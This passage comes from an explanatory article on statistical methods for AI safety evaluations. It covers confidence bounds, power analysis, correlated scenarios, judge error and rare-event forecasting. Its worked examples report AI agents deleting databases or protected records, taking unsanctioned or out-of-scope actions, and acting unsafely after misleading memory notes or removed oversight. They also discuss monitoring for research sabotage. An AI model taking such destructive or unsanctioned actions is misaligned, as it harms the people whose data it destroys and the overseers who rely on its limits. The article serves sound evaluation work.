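| Shapira and colleagues | 1 shared laboratory | 1, lasting two weeks | 2 |
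| Ng and colleagues, main pilot | 3 levels of water scarcity | 3 per level | 1 |
| Andrews and colleagues | 2 maps | 23 games in all | 4 |

Running many trials can't make up for testing few models or cases. The 2,000 trials by Barkett and colleagues measure precisely how one model behaves in one business case, but they show almost nothing about other models or cases.

Counting agents can also overstate the sample size. Nine runs with 25 agents each don't give 225 independent observations, because the same 25 characters appear in every run and the agents in each run share a world. Ng and colleagues warn against counting them that way and say that the study is too small to support conclusions about a wider population. In a separate experiment, they varied how much new memory an agent had to build up before it could revise its self-description. Five of 25 agents revised it at the lowest threshold,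 two at the middle one and one at the highest. Even if the agents were independent, a gap as large as five versus one would arise by chance about one time in five. Many agents also died early, which left them less time to revise their self-descriptions.

Andrews and colleagues call their 23 games a pilot and decline to rank the models. The agents won only three games, and the differences between models were well within chance (p = 0.53). The researchers also checked how often agents carried out their written plans, using 142 planned actions from 27 turns in 13 games. They picked turns from early, middle and late play, but not at random. They had meant to use 35 turns, but one contained no plan, and the labelling model's output was unusable for seven others, six of them from GPT-5.4. Their error bars treat the 142 actions as independent, although many come from the same game.

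### After a clean record

If an agent deletes the database on a share p of visits, the chance of seeing no deletions in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a deletion | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

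For more than about 30 trials, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation.

A rate of 3% may sound low, but the risk compounds over visits. The chance of at least one deletion in N visits is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the deletion rate is at the upper bound for 100 clean trials, the chance of at least one deletion in the next 100 real visits is 95%. The storage company expects 200 visits to a doubtful database in 10,000 tasks, so 100 clean trials are compatible with anywhere from zero to about six expected deletions. The evaluator would need about 600 clean trials to lower the upper bound to one expected deletion.

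Pooling several models can make a clean record look stronger than it is. In AISI's 122 runs, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined, which gives an upper bound of 6.6% on the rate of such actions. But each of those models had only about nine runs, and the bound for a single model with nine clean runs is 28%.

### Intervals and comparisons

Much of the current advice on uncertainty in AI evaluations goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For yes-or-no results,

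standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. The method relies on large samples and breaks down when events are rare. After zero events the standard error is zero, which would imply that the agent is perfectly safe.

The Wilson interval works better for small counts. With z = 1.96 and a measured rate p, its limits are

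[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

An agent acted outside the scope of the test in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%). Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%). Both intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent.

Comparing two rates takes more data than many evaluators expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

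n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. If a warning cuts deletions from 10% to 5%, the evaluator needs about 430 trials with the warning and 430 without. With 50 of each, the experiment would detect the difference only about one time in six, so a finding of "no significant effect" would mean very little. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials per group. Miller recommends making this calculation, known as a power analysis, before running an experiment.

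### Why repeating a scenario is not enough

The easiest way to reach 430 trials is to run a few scenarios many times. But a test result has two sources of error: the model may answer the same scenario differently each time, and the chosen scenarios may be unusually safe or dangerous. Repeats reduce only the first. In Miller's framework, with n scenarios and K trials of each,

variance of the measured rate = (variance between scenarios + average variance within a scenario ÷ K) ÷ n

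Suppose an agent deletes the database half the time in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest, so its overall rate is 5%. If an evaluator runs 500 different scenarios once each, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. Running ten scenarios 50 times each raises it to 4.8 points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

There is also a 35% chance that none of the ten scenarios is dangerous. The evaluator would then see no deletions in 500 trials, wrongly treat the trials as independent visits, and calculate an upper bound of 0.6% on the deletion rate, when the true rate is eight times that. With only ten scenarios, the clean record shows that at most 26% of scenarios are dangerous.

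For two models, *The Memory Trap* reports 120 runs of each high-stakes task with notes, or 12,000 trials for each set of 100 tasks. It correctly bases its intervals on variation between tasks, so the extra trials do not make the results look more certain than 100 tasks can justify.

Different scenarios can also overlap. The 1,249 items in AURA-Eval come from 157 original trajectories, and several versions of the same smart-home incident are likely to produce similar results. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

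design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of items per seed, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same seed, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). AURA-Eval has about eight items per seed. If we assume ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, and the 1,249 items give as much information about a model's average rate as roughly 400 independent items. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much as 157 independent items. With ρ again assumed to be 0.3, the 142 planned actions in CivBench would give as much as about 36 independent actions.

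Related questions can greatly reduce the effective sample size of a real evaluation. Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions.

Shang and colleagues avoided having to guess ρ. They drew 157 seeds at random from their set, allowing repeats, kept every item from each seed drawn, and recalculated the results. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results as their margin of error.

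Even a correct interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling a limited number of questions. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For constructed scenarios, that population is whatever the same authors and language models might have written. An interval of 4% to 6% therefore applies to the rate across scenarios of the same kind, and the rate on real visits could lie well outside it.

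### When the judge makes mistakes

An evaluator who runs thousands of trials usually needs a language model to label them. If the behaviour is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases:

share flagged = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains sabotage, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 9 real cases and about 200 false ones. The apparent rate of sabotage is 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate. The same judge would be adequate if sabotage were common. At a rate of 30%, about 95% of its flags would be correct.

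In AISI's April 2026 case study, every flagged conversation that people checked was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues report that the agents had mostly given reasonable explanations for work that was imperfect but not sabotage. A reader who saw only the flag rate might have concluded that these models occasionally sabotage research.

Reading the flagged conversations removes false alarms, but the people at AISI read only some of them. If they had read 30 and found only false alarms, up to 9.5% of the remaining flags could still be real, by the same formula as for clean trials. Reading flags also can't reveal cases the judge missed, and Souly and colleagues had no confirmed sabotage to tune their judge on. An evaluator can plant known examples among the transcripts and count how many the judge finds, though real sabotage may be harder to spot.

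An evaluator could also correct the rate with the formula above, but this requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. In the invented example, an evaluator who believed the false-alarm rate was 1.8% instead of 2% would estimate the sabotage rate at 0.33%, more than three times the true rate, and one who believed it was 2.2% would get a negative estimate.

The judges in AURA-Eval face an easier task, because unsafe actions are common there. The five-judge panel agreed with people on 79% of 84 answers, with an interval of 69% to 86%. Shang and colleagues deliberately included answers that split the judges, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher. When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label 97% of the time. An evaluator with little time for reading should therefore start with the split decisions.

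Judge errors matter most for the lowest rates in that study. The frontier models acted unsafely on about 5% to 7% of items with a safe path. If the judges wrongly marked 4% of safe answers as unsafe, more than half of those unsafe verdicts could be mistakes. The rates of 27% to 40% on items without a safe path would change much less.

### Measuring rare events

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating them where deletions are likely. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides visits into groups, tests each group separately and weights each group's results by how common it is in real use.

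Suppose 5% of real visits come with a misleading note. The agent deletes the database on 40% of those visits and on 0.1% of the rest, so the overall rate is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 2.1%

A random sample of 400 visits would include only about 20 with a note, and the estimated deletion rate would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Testing 200 visits with a note and 200 without, then weighting each group by how often it occurs, reduces the standard error to under 0.3 points, about as good as a random sample of 2,700. Without the weighting, the evaluator would report a deletion rate of about 20%, because visits with a note would be overrepresented.

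Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual sessions. If a kind of session is 50 times as common in the test as in real use, each one counts for a fiftieth as much in the average. Both methods need reliable information about real traffic, such as a company's own logs. They can also produce unstable results. In the example, a single deletion among the 200 routine visits would add nearly half a percentage point to the estimate. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of sessions that the test leaves out.

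*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating to events too rare to observe. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 replies will almost always look safe if an evaluator tries it once, but it is a sign that a larger set of queries may include some that produce them more often.

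The method depends on how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−log(highest probability among n queries) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size. If it keeps shrinking by this proportion with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. The chance of at least one bad reply across all queries is then

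1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

with pᵢ the elicitation probability of query i.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the values instead of the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A developer can use such forecasts to learn that a problem is likely to appear after release, but not to predict how many databases a company will lose.

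Applying the method to agents would also take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a specific sentence directly from the model, which takes a single calculation. An agent can reason in many different ways before it deletes a database, so an evaluator would have to run it many thousands of times on each prefix to measure a probability of one in 10,000. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones.

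### Paired comparisons and preregistration

To find out whether a change makes an agent safer, an evaluator can test both versions on the same scenarios. Some scenarios are dangerous for any agent, and a paired comparison stops these from adding noise to the difference. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example says a third, but his formula gives a half.)

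Suppose an evaluator runs each of 200 scenarios twice, once with a warning and once without. The agent deletes the database in 20 scenarios without the warning and in 10 with it. Treating the two sets of runs as separate samples gives p = 0.06. Suppose also that the agent deleted the database only without the warning in 12 scenarios, and only with it in 2. If the warning made no difference, these 14 scenarios should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.013.

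Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the model's answers, so some of those 14 scenarios may have changed by chance. Running each version several times would help, which makes repeats more useful here than for estimating an overall rate.

If an evaluator checks 20 behaviours, and each independent check has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed. Choosing which runs to exclude or how to score them after seeing the results adds more chances for a false positive. Preregistration guards against this by fixing these choices, including which behaviours to check, in writing before the evaluator sees the results.

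Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This is also the upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that never appears in 100,000 replies. Because the hypothesis states a threshold, later evidence could disprove it.

To compare rates descriptively, the researchers needed a rule for behaviours with no recorded cases, because you can't calculate the factor by which a rate has risen from zero. They added half a case to every count and one reply to every total, so zero cases in 100,000 replies became about 0.5 per 100,000. With so few events, the choice of rule can noticeably change the result, which is a good reason to make it in advance.

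### What a few runs can establish

One confirmed case shows that an agent can do something, but gives very little information about how often it does. One deletion in 100 trials is compatible with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

Small samples can also reveal large differences. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted the protected records in none of ten runs when it had no memory of earlier work, and in all ten when it had the old note. If the note had no effect, a split this extreme would happen about once in 92,000 experiments. The corresponding bounds on the deletion rate are 26% or less without the note and 74% or more with it.

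A large difference can remain clear even if the trials are somewhat dependent. In AURA-Eval, removing oversight made 45 of 86 safe cases unsafe, and increasing the scale made 14 of 78 unsafe. The Wilson intervals are 42–63% and 11–28%. If dependence between cases halved the effective sample sizes, the intervals would widen to 38–66% and 9–33% but still not overlap.

The size of an effect is much less certain than its direction, especially when the estimate comes from one scenario. The ten-run comparison showed a difference of 100 percentage points. *The Memory Trap* tested the same model on 100 coding scenarios, and the model acted unsafely in 0.4% of cases without memory and 49% with its own notes. The ten-run comparison was right about the direction, but a company that used it to estimate how often notes lead to unsafe actions would have arrived at about twice the rate found in the larger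 test.
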